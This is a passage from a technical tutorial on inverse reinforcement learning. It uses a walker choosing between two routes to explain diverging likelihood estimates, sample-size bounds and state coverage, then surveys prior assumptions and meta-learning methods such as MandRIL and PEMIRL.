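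A symmetric interval is also a poor approximation with so few data. A common alternative keeps every value whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum, a cut-off that gives 95% intervals in large samples. For one meadow walk out of five, this interval runs from −4.4 to 0.5. It extends further below the estimate than above it because very negative sums all predict nearly the same behaviour.

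### Estimates that run to infinity

About 21% of the time, the walker takes the paved path on all five walks. The likelihood is then

$$\left(\frac{1}{1+e^w}\right)^5,$$

which rises towards 1 as $w$ becomes more negative and never reaches a maximum. Whatever estimate the observer proposes, a lower one fits better.

A fitting program will still print a number. If gradient ascent starts with both weights at zero and takes steps of size 1, it gives these results:

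| Steps | Sum of the weights | Predicted meadow walks | Standard error from the curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −3.0 | 4.6% | 2.1 |
| 100 | −5.3 | 0.5% | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | −7.6 | 0.05% | 20 |

The printed sum depends on when the program stopped. Each step is smaller than the last, so a program that stops once the changes become small will report that it has converged. The predicted behaviour does converge, because the predicted probability of a meadow walk approaches zero, which is its observed frequency.

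When transitions are deterministic, the trajectory model belongs to the exponential families, a class of models in which statisticians already know this problem. In *Likelihood Inference in Exponential Families and Directions of Recession*, Geyer (2009) proves that the maximum likelihood estimate exists if and only if the likelihood is constant along every direction of recession, meaning every direction in weight space along which the likelihood never decreases. *A local approach to estimation in discrete loglinear models* (2015) cites a similar condition that Fienberg and Rinaldo proved in 2012 for tables of counts, where the observed totals must lie strictly inside the region of possible totals. In the two-route example, the observed fraction of meadow walks must lie strictly between 0 and 1 for the estimate to exist.

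In reward learning, a weight vector $\delta$, treated as a candidate reward, is a direction of recession exactly when no available trajectory has a higher total $\delta \cdot f(\tau)$ than the demonstrations have on average, which means that every demonstration is optimal under $\delta$. By Geyer's condition, the maximum likelihood estimate therefore does not exist if some reward makes every demonstration optimal without giving every trajectory the same total. Scaling up such a reward always improves the fit, which sends the estimate to infinity. These are the rewards that Ng and Russell originally set out to find.

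Often, the demonstrations don't include a feature that the agent could have encountered. A reward that penalises only this feature makes every demonstration optimal, so the feature's estimated weight goes to minus infinity. If we fitted Ziebart and colleagues' model to one taxi driver whose few recorded trips included no hard left turns, we would infer an infinite dislike of them. The problem gets worse as the reward becomes more flexible. If every state-action pair has its own weight, the estimate can be finite only if the demonstrations include every available action in every state the agent can reach.

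More demonstrations help only if they include some exceptions. A walker whose true sum is −5 has a 97% chance of taking the paved path on all of the first five walks, and a 51% chance of taking it on all of the first 100. An agent that always takes the best action never makes an exception, so no finite rewards maximize the likelihood, however long the observer watches. Such an agent has a temperature of zero, which the model can reproduce only with infinitely large rewards.

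#### Detecting the problem

Geyer gives an example of a model with 64 parameters fitted to a table of 128 counts. The best fit was at infinity, with an expected count of zero in 16 of the cells, but the standard statistical software R gave no warning. Eck and Geyer (2018), in *Computationally efficient likelihood inference in exponential families*, say that most software either does not check for this or uses weak checks that are often wrong. An exact check solves a series of linear programs, which can take minutes even for toy problems. Eck and Geyer propose looking instead for directions in which the Fisher information is close to zero at the fitted values. The Fisher information measures how much can be learned from the data about each direction, and at a temperature of 1 it equals the curvature matrix.

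In reward learning, curvature along a direction can be low at the fitted weights either because that direction is flat for every possible dataset, like the difference between the grass and gate weights, or because the estimate is diverging. Computing the curvature at zero weights as well helps distinguish these causes. For the five paved walks, the difference between the weights has zero curvature both at zero weights and after 100 steps. The curvature of the sum falls from 0.25 at zero weights to 0.005 after 100 steps, which indicates that the estimate was diverging in that direction.

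#### An interval without an estimate

Five paved walks give no estimate, but they still provide information. The cut-off of 1.92 keeps every sum for which $5\log(1+e^w) \le 1.92$, which means every value below −0.76. This interval includes the true value, but the calculation behind the cut-off assumes an estimate well away from the boundary. If the true sum were −0.5, the walker would take the paved path five times in a row 9.3% of the time, and the interval would exclude the true value each time. This outcome alone exceeds the 5% error rate that the interval is supposed to have.

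Geyer instead uses the exact probability of the observed result. We look for the sum at which five paved walks in a row would have a probability of only 5%:

$$\left(\frac{1}{1+e^w}\right)^5 = 0.05, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad w = -0.20.$$

The one-sided 95% interval contains every sum below −0.20, which rules out a walker who crosses the meadow on more than 45% of walks. So five paved walks show that the walker prefers the paved path, but they don't limit how strong that preference could be. If one of the five walks crosses the meadow instead, the estimated strength is finite, but the direction of the preference is in doubt.

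### How the error shrinks with more demonstrations

The standard-error formula is an approximation for large samples. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a bound for finite samples. It concerns the min-max loss, which is the same as the likelihood on any dataset if transitions are deterministic. It covers rewards that are weighted sums of $d$ features and assumes that the true weights are identified and that the observer knows a limit on their size. For a soft-optimal demonstrator in a deterministic environment at a temperature of 1, the bound is

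$$(\hat\theta - \theta^\star)^\top H\,(\hat\theta - \theta^\star) \;\lesssim\; \frac{d\,\log(1/\delta)}{n} + \frac{B^2 \log^2(1/\delta)}{\kappa\, n^2}.$$

The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, up to a constant factor. $B$ is an upper limit on the length of the vector of feature totals, and $\kappa$ is the smallest curvature in any direction. The second term soon becomes negligible, and doubling the number of demonstrations then halves the squared error.

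The bound applies only once $n$ exceeds a minimum proportional to $B^2 d\log(1/\delta)/\kappa$. This minimum is needed because the curvature varies, whereas the derivation of the standard error treated it as constant, which is reasonable only if the estimate is close to the truth. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit how fast the curvature can change. For the walker, their argument implies that changing the sum by 1 multiplies or divides $p(1-p)$ by at most 2.72. Going from −1 to −2, for example, reduces it from 0.197 to 0.105. Above the minimum sample size, the estimate is probably close enough to the truth for the curvature to stay within this factor.

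With the constants from the proof and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound applies to the walker with a true sum of −1 only after about 380 walks. At that point, it guarantees an error of at most about 0.8. Judging by the standard-error formula, the actual error after 380 walks is usually below 0.25, so the bound is loose. For a true sum of −5, the bound applies only after about 11,000 walks.

A second version of the theorem has no minimum sample size, but its error bound grows with the range of weights the observer allows. For five walks, assuming the sum lies between −5 and 5, the error bound is about 216. The allowed range is only 10 wide, so the bound adds no information. For a few demonstrations, listing the possible outcomes or computing Geyer's interval is much more informative.

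In a deterministic environment, no method can learn the weights at a substantially faster rate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for any given neighbourhood of rewards and large enough $n$, every estimator has a squared error of at least a constant times $d/n$, with probability at least one half, for some true reward in that neighbourhood. The neighbourhood can be arbitrarily small, so knowing roughly where the true weights lie does not improve the rate. This lower bound matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors.

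#### Why a small error bound can hide a wrong reward

The left side of the upper bound is a squared distance that weights the error in each direction by the curvature in that direction, so a large error in a weakly determined direction contributes little. The lower bound uses the same measure.

In one dimension, the curvature-weighted error is $p(1-p)(\hat w - w)^2$. Its expected value in large samples is $1/n$ for both the walker with a sum of −1 and the walker with a sum of −5. But after 602 walks, the standard error of the weight is 0.09 for the first walker and 0.5 for the second, so the expected squared error in the weight is about 30 times larger for the second.

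With several features, well-determined and badly determined weights can occur in the same reward. Suppose that on one morning in a hundred the meadow path has a puddle, which the walker can see from home, and that the puddle has a weight of −1. The meadow's total is then −2 on those mornings, and the walker crosses it 12% of the time. For the sum $w$ and the puddle weight, in that order, the curvature matrix is

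$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1957 & 0.0010 \\ 0.0010 & 0.0010 \end{pmatrix}.$$

After 100 walks, the formula gives a standard error of 0.23 for the sum and 3.1 for the puddle weight. Each of these errors adds about 0.01 to the curvature-weighted measure, so reporting only the measure's total would not show that the puddle weight was almost unknown.

Even the figure of 3.1 is too optimistic, because 100 walks include only one puddle morning on average. The possible results of a likelihood fit are:

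| What happened on the puddle mornings | Probability in 100 walks | Estimated puddle weight |
|---|---|---|
| There were none | 37% | undetermined |
| The walker always took the paved path | 52% | minus infinity |
| The walker always crossed the meadow | 5% | plus infinity |
| The walker did each at least once | 7% | finite |

In the first row, the min-max loss drives the fitted puddle weight to minus infinity if no puddle morning occurs. The loss compares the recorded number of puddles, which is then zero, with the number expected over all mornings, which is slightly above zero because 1% of mornings have puddles. The observer then concludes that the walker detests puddles, even though the walker never encountered one.

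Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, close to the true weights, the curvature-weighted error is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) between the true and predicted distributions of trajectories. A small error therefore guarantees good predictions of behaviour in the environment where the demonstrations took place. That is enough for imitation, but transfer to a new environment may depend on one of the weakly determined weights. In a wet valley where every path to the shop has puddles, the observer's predictions would depend almost entirely on a weight that 100 walks in dry country barely determined.

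#### The cost of luck

Random transitions can make the min-max estimate less precise. The general bound uses an effective dimension in place of $d$. When the temperature is 1 and the demonstrator is soft-optimal, this dimension equals $d$ plus a term for the variation the environment adds to the feature totals.

The farmer's coin, which puts either no gate or two gates on the meadow path, shows how large this term can be. Suppose the observer fits only the sum of the grass and gate weights and assigns half of it to each. The effective dimension is then 1.34 instead of 1. Reaching a standard error of 0.5 takes 28 walks with the min-max loss, compared with 21 with the likelihood, because the extra walks are needed to average out the coin tosses.

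Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect that maximum likelihood avoids this extra error in general when the model is correct, but have not proved it. Their lower bound shows only that no method can beat $d/n$, which leaves a gap between the two bounds whenever chance adds variation.

### Seeing every state the expert visits

The puddle weight is hard to learn mainly because puddle mornings are rare. If the reward has a separate weight for each state, the weight of every rarely visited state is hard to learn for the same reason. It therefore makes sense to check whether the demonstrations include every state the expert ever visits before asking how accurate the weights are.

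Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, give a bound that answers this. Suppose the expert visits $S$ different states, and let $p_{\min}$ be the probability that one demonstration includes the state it is least likely to include. A given state is missing from all $n$ demonstrations with probability at most $(1-p_{\min})^n$, which is at most $e^{-n p_{\min}}$. The probability that at least one of the $S$ states is missing is at most $S$ times this. Setting $S e^{-n p_{\min}}$ equal to $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

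$$n \ge \frac{\log(S/\delta)}{p_{\min}}.$$

This bound depends mostly on the rarest state, because the number of states enters only through a logarithm. The three states in the two-route example are home, the meadow and the paved path. For $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 16 walks if the true sum is −1 and 612 if it is −5. The exact numbers of walks needed to see the meadow at least once with 95% probability are 10 and 447, respectively.

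If an expert always takes the same action in a given state, seeing that state once reveals the expert's policy there. Lazzati and Metelli use this to recover a particular reward exactly from demonstrations that include every state the expert visits. This reward is an average over a bounded part of the identified set, so it is not necessarily the expert's own reward.

A soft-optimal expert requires many more demonstrations because the observer has to estimate probabilities. In this case, the average reward for an action is the logarithm of its probability, up to rescaling, which is the same reward that a cloned policy provides. To estimate all these logarithms to within $\epsilon$, the paper's bound requires

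$$n \ge \frac{16 \log^2(4SA/\delta)}{p_{\min}\,\pi_{\min}\,\epsilon^2},$$

where $A$ is the number of actions and $\pi_{\min}$ is the probability of the expert's least likely action. The factor $\pi_{\min}$ appears because a logarithm magnifies errors in small probabilities. If the true probability is 0.01, an estimate of 0.02 is off by only one percentage point, but its logarithm is off by 0.69.

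Suppose an environment has 20 states and 5 actions, as in Villin and colleagues' experiments, and that $p_{\min}$ is 0.1, $\pi_{\min}$ is 0.05 and $\delta$ is 0.05. Seeing every state takes 60 demonstrations. The bound requires about a million to estimate every log-probability to within 0.5. A standard-error calculation for a single action with probability 0.05, in a state that appears in one demonstration in ten, gives about 3,000. The bound is very conservative, but even 3,000 is far more than the 100 demonstrations that Villin and colleagues used.

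Longer demonstrations can improve coverage by giving the expert more time to reach rare states. They don't help if the start of the episode determines whether a state occurs, as with the puddle. Lazzati and Metelli also point out that when the cost of the data depends on the total number of steps, extending each demonstration may raise $p_{\min}$ but also raises the cost of every demonstration.

The bound in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* does not require the demonstrations to cover every state. If a few features describe the reward, a weight learned in one state applies in all the others, so an unvisited state is a problem only if it has a feature of its own. Such a feature weakens the bound through $\kappa$, because features that the agent rarely has a chance to encounter have low curvature.

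### Sample sizes that do not count demonstrations

Papers on inverse reinforcement learning often state a sample complexity, the number of samples that guarantees a given accuracy. A sample is not always a demonstration, so a reader who assumes it is may badly misjudge how many demonstrations are needed.

In *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2019) show that on the order of $S^2\log(SA)$ observed transitions are enough to find a reward that makes a given policy optimal. The learner uses these transitions to estimate the environment's transition probabilities. The expert's policy is already known, so the result doesn't bound the number of demonstrations needed to learn it.

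Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how many samples it takes to estimate the entire set of rewards that are consistent with an optimal expert. For episodes of $H$ steps and an accuracy of $\epsilon$, they prove a lower bound of the order

$$\frac{H^3 S A}{\epsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + S\Big).$$

Here the learner can query a simulator, choosing any state and action and seeing which state follows. A person watching demonstrations can't do this. The bound grows with the number of actions because the learner must find out where each action leads, including actions the expert never takes.

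In *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024) measure data in episodes. In one setting the episodes are already recorded, and in another the learner collects them by exploring the environment. The recorded episodes can come from a policy other than the expert's, as long as the data also show what the expert would do in the states visited.

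| Work | What a sample is | What the learner already knows |
|---|---|---|
| *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | A complete demonstration | The transition probabilities |
| Lazzati and Metelli | A complete demonstration | Nothing about the transition probabilities |
| Komanduru and Honorio | An observed transition | The expert's policy |
| Metelli and colleagues | A query to a simulator | Neither the policy nor the transition probabilities |
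| Zhao and colleagues | A recorded or exploratory episode | Neither the policy nor the transition probabilities |

An observer of the two-route example already has a map, so it does not need to learn the transition probabilities. For a robot in an unfamiliar building, learning them might be most of the work. The robot could reduce that work by exploring without the expert. But exploring would not make the expert's rare choices more frequent, so the robot would still need as many demonstrations to measure how strongly the expert prefers one route to another.

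## Narrowing the reward with prior knowledge

Five walks may give no finite estimate of the sum of the walker's two weights, and the observer cannot determine from any number of walks how much of that sum belongs to grass and how much to gates. To narrow the answer without new data, the observer has to make an assumption.

Some assumptions are conventions for picking one reward to report from the identified set, much as map-makers choose sea level as height zero. Others are claims about the agent, such as that it cares only about grass and gates, and these can be false.

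*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) finds no consensus on how to pick a reward from the identified set. Some methods choose the reward under which the demonstrated policy beats the next-best one by the widest margin, while others choose a reward that depends only on the state. The choice does not harm predictions in the original environment as long as the chosen reward reproduces the agent's policy. In a new environment, however, it amounts to an assumption about parts of the reward that the demonstrations did not reveal.

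### A short list of features

Much early work assumed that a few hand-chosen features account for the whole reward. Xu and colleagues describe such a feature list as a strong prior on what matters in the task. The list lets an observer apply a weight learned in one place everywhere else, and it rules out most potential-based shaping.

The assumption misleads when the list omits something the agent cares about. Suppose the observer lists grass but not gates. With unlimited walks, the fitted weight for grass is −1 because it includes the gate's +0.5, and the predictions for the two original paths are exactly right. If someone then removes the gate, the observer still predicts that the walker will cross the meadow on 26.9% of walks, but the true figure falls to 18.2%.

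This doesn't show up in the fit. After 100 walks, the standard error of the grass weight is about 0.23, and the curvature matrix has no flat direction because there is only one weight. The walks still can't separate the two features, but the curvature test can show this only when both are on the list.

The observer can detect the omission only if the missing feature varies. If the gate were off its hinges on some mornings and the walker could see this from home, the walker would cross the meadow less often on those mornings. No single weight for grass would fit the crossing frequencies on both kinds of morning.

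### A prior distribution over rewards

A gentler assumption is that some rewards are more plausible than others. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007, expresses this as a prior distribution $P(\theta)$ over the weights and combines it with the likelihood of the demonstrations $D$:

$$P(\theta \mid D) \propto P(D \mid \theta)\,P(\theta).$$

The result is the posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each candidate reward given the data. For a single estimate, an observer can take the peak of the posterior, where the log-likelihood plus the log of the prior is highest. If the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the log of the prior is $-w^2/(2\sigma^2)$ plus a constant, so maximising the posterior is the same as maximum likelihood with a penalty on large weights. Engineers often add such a penalty to stop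 the weights from growing without limit, and so implicitly adopt a prior.

Suppose none of five walks crosses the meadow, so that maximum likelihood sends the sum $w$ to minus infinity. With a normal prior on the sum, the observer maximises

$$-5\log(1+e^w) - \frac{w^2}{2\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad w = -5\sigma^2\,\frac{e^w}{1+e^w}.$$

The equation has one solution for each $\sigma$. The last column below comes from the whole posterior instead of its peak.

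| Standard deviation of the prior | Best estimate of the sum | Predicted meadow walks | Probability that the walker prefers the meadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.18 | 23.6% | 4.2% |
| 3 | −2.74 | 6.1% | 0.5% |
| 10 | −4.67 | 0.9% | 0.1% |

Every row uses the same five walks, so the estimates differ only because the priors differ. The direction of the preference does come from the walks, since the observer initially gives an even chance that the walker prefers the meadow and, after seeing the walks, puts that chance below 5% in every row.

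Widening the prior does not make it neutral. Before we observe any walks, a standard deviation of 10 implies a chance of about 65% that the walker takes one of the two paths more than 99% of the time.

The narrowest prior comes closest to the true sum of −1, but only because that value is typical under it. If the true sum were −5, the walker would take the paved path 100 times in a row about half the time. With a standard deviation of 1, the best estimate from those 100 walks would still be only −3.36, which predicts five times as many meadow walks as the true sum does. The prior soon matters less when the data include both choices. If 27 of 100 walks cross the meadow, standard deviations of 1 and 3 give estimates of −0.95 and −0.99.

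More walks never weaken the prior's effect on how the total weight is split between grass and gates. Suppose each weight has an independent normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that unlimited walks have shown the sum of the two weights to be −1. The posterior for the gate's weight then has mean −0.5 and standard deviation 0.71, which leaves only a 24% chance that the walker likes gates, although this walker does. The mean is −0.5 because the prior treats the two features alike, so each gets half of the sum.

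If the observer knew enough about gates to justify putting the gate's weight at 0.5, give or take 0.1, the estimate for grass would change to −1.49. Assuming the same range for the gate's weight without good reason would give an equally precise estimate.

### Sparse and low-rank rewards

A penalty on squared weights spreads weight across all the features that could explain a preference. A sparsity assumption instead favours rewards with few non-zero weights, on the grounds that most agents care about few things.

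The sparsity assumption fails in the two-route example. Two weight vectors, (−1, 0) and (0, −1), explain the walks with one non-zero weight, so sparsity doesn't favour either. The usual computational substitute, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights, doesn't choose between them either, because every split of −1 into two weights that are zero or negative has an absolute sum of 1. The true weights have an absolute sum of 2, so the penalty is larger for them.

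Shehab and colleagues apply sparsity to time by assuming that the reward changes rarely. They study agents whose reward may differ at every step of an episode, such as an animal that explores, becomes thirsty and later heads home. Kim and colleagues obtained strong identification from a fixed reward and a known deadline. That result no longer holds when the reward can change, but the sparsity assumption recovers part of it.

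Their algorithm starts at the end of the episode and finds the longest final stretch that one constant reward can explain. It then repeats the search on the steps before that stretch, until it reaches the first step. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of reward changes in polynomial time when the policy is known exactly.

An observer with recorded trajectories can only estimate the action probabilities, and small errors could wrongly rule out a constant reward. Shehab and colleagues therefore accept any reward whose action log-probabilities fall within a tolerance of the estimates. They tested this in a grid of 25 squares with five actions and 50 time steps, during which the reward changed five times. The agreement score compares the inferred stretches of constant reward with the true ones. It is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random guesses.

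| Trajectories | Changes found (true number 5) | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

The errors all go toward simpler rewards, because fewer trajectories make the band wider and a simpler reward then fits inside it. An observer with 200,000 trajectories would conclude that the agent's goals changed about once. The observer needs so many trajectories because it must estimate a separate set of action probabilities for each square at each time step, and because the tests used a very cautious confidence level of 99.99%.

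Shehab and colleagues also consider rewards that combine a few unknown features with weights that change over time. If we write the reward at each time step as a column of a matrix, every column is a weighted sum of the same few features, and the matrix therefore has low rank. Minimising the rank directly is hard, so they minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard convex substitute.

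They tested whether such a reward transfers to grids with added barriers or squares that are hard to leave. With the added barriers, the inferred reward gave the true agent's trajectories a log-likelihood of −1.252, compared with −1.250 for the true reward and −1.324 for Ziebart and colleagues' method with a constant reward. With the hard-to-leave squares, the figures were −1.244, −1.222 and −1.328, respectively. These are good results, but the test supplied the exact policy instead of a few demonstrations, and the true reward did consist of two features, as assumed. The experiment therefore shows how much a correct assumption can help, but doesn't test what happens when the assumption is false.

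### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists often assume that they know the reward of one action, such as staying out of a market. Geng, Nassif and colleagues (2020) apply this assumption to inverse reinforcement learning in *Deep PQR*. They call the action with the known reward the anchor action, which is typically doing nothing, with a reward of zero.

By Cao and colleagues' theorem, unlimited demonstrations leave one free number for each state. Knowing one reward in each state supplies exactly that many equations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalises the assumption to a known weighted average of the rewards in each state:

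$$\sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\,r(s,a) = g(s).$$

The observer chooses the weights $\mu$ and the values $g$. Putting all the weight on one action gives an anchor action, while equal weights fix the plain average. The method, called GenPQR, has three steps, here for a temperature of 1:

1. Estimate the policy with any method that predicts action probabilities, and take logarithms.
2. Solve the following equation for $Q$, where $\bar Q(s) = \sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a)$:
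$$Q(s,a) = \log\pi(a \mid s) - g(s) + \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s' \mid s,a)\,\bar Q(s').$$
3. Compute the reward $r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s) + g(s)$.

The log-probabilities are already a reward that reproduces the behaviour. The second step finds the potential shaping that turns them into the only equivalent reward with the required averages. In the two-step version of the walk, if we set the rewards for taking the paved path, following it and crossing the meadow to zero, the procedure gives −1 for setting off towards the meadow. The −1 actually comes from crossing the meadow, but the total is correct.

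This choice of zero doesn't affect comparisons between policies in the same environment with the same discount factor, because the paper proves that every equivalent reward gives the same difference in value between any two policies. Under new dynamics or a new discount factor, the true reward has to satisfy the normalisation for the comparisons to be valid.

An error in an assumption can cause larger errors in the inferred reward. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the observer assumes that resting gives a reward of 0 everywhere, but resting in the meadow actually gives 1 per step. Resting keeps the agent in place, so the discounted error adds up to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. The inferred reward for leaving the meadow is then 10 too low, and the inferred reward for entering it is 9 too high. The observer still predicts behavior in the original environment perfectly, because these errors are potential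 shaping.

Even an error that is the same for every action can matter when the agent gets a new option. Suppose another walker values the meadow path at 1 and the paved path at 2. An observer who sets the paved path to zero infers −1 for the meadow and correctly predicts how often the walker takes each. If the walker can now also stay at home, which the observer correctly values at 0, the observer predicts that it will do so on 42% of days, but it will actually do so on only 9%.

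Geng and colleagues' original procedure learns the value of the anchor action only from the times when the agent took it. GenPQR uses transitions from all actions, which helps when the anchor is rare. The 2025 paper compares the two in a simulated environment where an anchor with zero reward really exists:

| Trajectories | Share of steps with the anchor action | Squared error, Deep PQR | Squared error, GenPQR |
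|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

With 40 actions and 2,500 trajectories, the error of Deep PQR exceeded 4, while that of GenPQR stayed below 0.5.

Observers can sometimes estimate the normalisation instead of assuming it. In a test with 20 actions, a second dataset contained outcomes for each state but not the actions that produced them. These outcomes gave the average reward in each state under the agent's policy. With 5,000 such records, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with the anchor alone.

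However, a normalisation does not replace missing demonstrations. After five paved walks, the estimated log-probability of the meadow is minus infinity, and so is its reward, whatever value the observer gives the paved path. The paper suggests setting a lower limit above zero on the estimated probabilities, but that limit then determines the estimated reward, just as the standard deviation of a prior does.

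### Averaging the compatible rewards

An observer can average all the rewards that fit the demonstrations instead of using a principle to pick one. Lazzati and Metelli propose using this average, the reward centroid, to choose actions in new environments. Expected total reward is linear in the reward function, so a policy's expected total reward under the centroid equals its average across all the compatible rewards. Planning with the centroid therefore gives the best average result for someone who considers those rewards equally likely.

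The identified set is usually unbounded, and an unbounded set has no average, so the observer must first set limits. In the two-route example, with unlimited walks, the centroid depends on them as follows:

| Limits on the weights | Centroid (grass, gate) |
|---|---|
| Both between −3 and 3 | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| Grass between −3 and 0, gate between −3 and 3 | (−1.5, 0.5) |
| Grass between −5 and 0, gate between −5 and 5 | (−2.5, 1.5) |

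The middle row gives the true weights by luck. That nobody likes grass is a plausible claim. The choice between 3 and 5 looks like a technical detail, but it changes both weights by 1.

If someone removes the gate, the three centroids predict meadow walks 38%, 18% and 8% of the time. The average is a reasonable compromise when a decision can't be delayed.

### Learning a prior from other tasks

All these assumptions come from the observer's judgement. An observer with demonstrations of many related tasks can instead use them to estimate which rewards are likely. People seem to do something similar when they guess a stranger's goal from one or two actions.

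#### MandRIL

Xu and colleagues store this experience in the starting point of the fitting algorithm. Their method, MandRIL, trains a neural network that computes rewards from images. It looks for initial parameters $\theta$ from which a few gradient steps on a new task's demonstrations lead to a good reward:

1. Start with random parameters $\theta$.
2. Draw several training tasks, and split each task's demonstrations into two groups.
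3. For each task, compute the gradient of the negative log-likelihood $L_1$ on the first group, and take one step, $\phi = \theta - \alpha\nabla L_1(\theta)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.
4. Compute the negative log-likelihood $L_2(\phi)$ of the second group under the adapted reward.
5. Change $\theta$ to reduce the total of these losses over the tasks, and return to step 2.

The fifth step differs from ordinary training because $\phi$ depends on $\theta$ through a gradient. By the chain rule,

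$$\nabla_\theta L_2(\phi) = \big(I - \alpha\nabla^2 L_1(\theta)\big)\,\nabla_\phi L_2(\phi).$$

Computing the second derivatives requires working out how the soft-optimal agent's visits change with the reward. Training therefore takes a lot of computation, and the method needs known transition probabilities and a manageable number of states. For a new task, the observer starts at the trained $\theta$ and follows the ordinary likelihood gradient. Xu and colleagues trained with one gradient step but found that performance on a new task kept improving with up to 20 steps.

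Starting at $\theta$ and stopping early acts much like a normal prior centred on $\theta$. Suppose the loss is quadratic with curvature $h$ in some direction. After $k$ gradient steps of size $\alpha$, a fraction $(1-\alpha h)^k$ of the original distance to the maximum likelihood estimate remains. A normal prior with variance $s^2$ leaves a fraction $1/(1+hs^2)$, so a suitable $s$ makes the two fractions equal. In a flat direction, where $h=0$, both fractions are 1 and the estimate stays at its starting point. Xu and colleagues caution that the comparison is only rough for deep networks.

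Suppose the reward has two weights, one for grass and one for gates, and earlier walks in places where the two occur separately led to initial weights of −1.2 and 0.6. A new walker then takes the paved path five times. One gradient step of size 1 changes the weights to −1.55 and 0.25, which gives a meadow walk a predicted probability of 21%. The gate's weight is still positive, as it should be, but only because of the earlier walks. The new walks lowered both weights, and a third step would make the gate's weight negative.

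Xu and colleagues (2019) tested the method in SpriteWorld, a simulated landscape seen from above. Each task had one goal object and two obstacles, and the agent preferred dirt to grass. The researchers gave the method demonstrations in one layout and scored the inferred reward in another layout with the same objects, where a reward that fits only the demonstrated route would score poorly.

MandRIL did well with fewer than 10 demonstrations, even for objects that were not in its training tasks. The other methods overfitted with that few. The strongest of them, training a new network from scratch, matched MandRIL with 20 or more demonstrations. Pre-training one reward on the average of all tasks gave worse results than starting from scratch, so MandRIL's advantage came from training for adaptation and not from the extra data alone.

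The second test took place in simulated houses, where the agent had to reach an object or place, or carry an object from one place to another. The network's input was the scene from the agent's viewpoint, with each pixel labelled by type of object. The researchers trained the network on 1,004 tasks and gave it five demonstrations of each new task.

| Method | Carrying, familiar houses | Navigation, familiar houses | All tasks, familiar houses | All tasks, new houses |
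|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.4% | 8.2% | 4.3% | 9.4% |
| Reward pre-trained on the average task | 37.3% | 83.7% | 60.8% | 73.3% |
| Reward from scratch | 42.4% | 87.9% | 65.4% | 76.5% |
| MandRIL before seeing the demonstrations | 6.0% | 35.3% | 20.7% | 25.3% |
| MandRIL | 52.3% | 90.7% | 77.3% | 82.6% |

The low scores before adaptation show that the five demonstrations were essential. In familiar houses, MandRIL's lead over training from scratch may be about 6 points instead of 12, mostly in the harder carrying tasks. Its reported total is 77.3%, but its carrying and navigation scores average 71.5%, and in the other rows the total is close to the plain average of the two.

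#### PEMIRL

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) introduces PEMIRL, which stores the experience differently, by describing each task with a short list of numbers $m$, the context variable. One network infers $m$ from a single demonstration, and another computes the reward $r(s,a,m)$. If tasks differ only in where the goal is, $m$ can encode the goal's position.

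PEMIRL needs no task labels for its training demonstrations, but without them the reward network could learn one average reward that does not depend on $m$. To prevent this, PEMIRL fits the demonstrations while also favouring high values of $\log q(m \mid \tau)$, where $q(m \mid \tau)$ is the probability that the inference network assigns to the context $m$ that generated the trajectory $\tau$. Together, the two parts make different contexts produce recognisably different behaviour. Training uses sampling and a discriminator, so it works for continuous movements without known transition probabilities.

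The two-route example shows why one context variable can determine weights that the walks alone leave undetermined. Suppose that, for all earlier walkers, the gate's weight was minus one third of the weight for grass. The possible rewards then form a line that crosses the identified set at a single point. If the two weights sum to −1, they must be −1.5 for grass and 0.5 for gates. For a new walker with a different ratio, the same method would infer the wrong weights with equal confidence.

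On four simulated movement tasks, PEMIRL's policies were about as good as those of one-shot imitation methods, which have no reward to reuse. The methods differed when Yu and colleagues changed the environment after the demonstration. They moved a barrier in a maze to the other side and disabled the two front legs of a simulated four-legged "ant". They then trained new policies on the inferred rewards. The table gives average true total reward, so higher is better.

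| Method | Maze with moved barrier | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| PEMIRL's old policy, unchanged | −28.9 | −46.8 |
| New policy, reward inferred without a context variable | −29.1 | −76.2 |
| New policy, PEMIRL's reward | −9.0 | 152.6 |
| Expert | −5.4 | 331.2 |

This is stronger evidence for the reward than a score in the original environment would be, because copying the demonstrated route no longer worked. However, the new tasks came from the same family as the training tasks, in which the main unknown was a position or direction.

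#### MPG

MandRIL and PEMIRL both need access to the environments of the training tasks. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, point out that people often have recordings of related tasks but can't recreate the environments they were made in. A company might have recordings of robots cleaning many homes but no way to rebuild those homes. Their method, MPG, needs only the recordings, a few demonstrations of the new task and an environment in which to practise it.

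MPG's reward has two parts:

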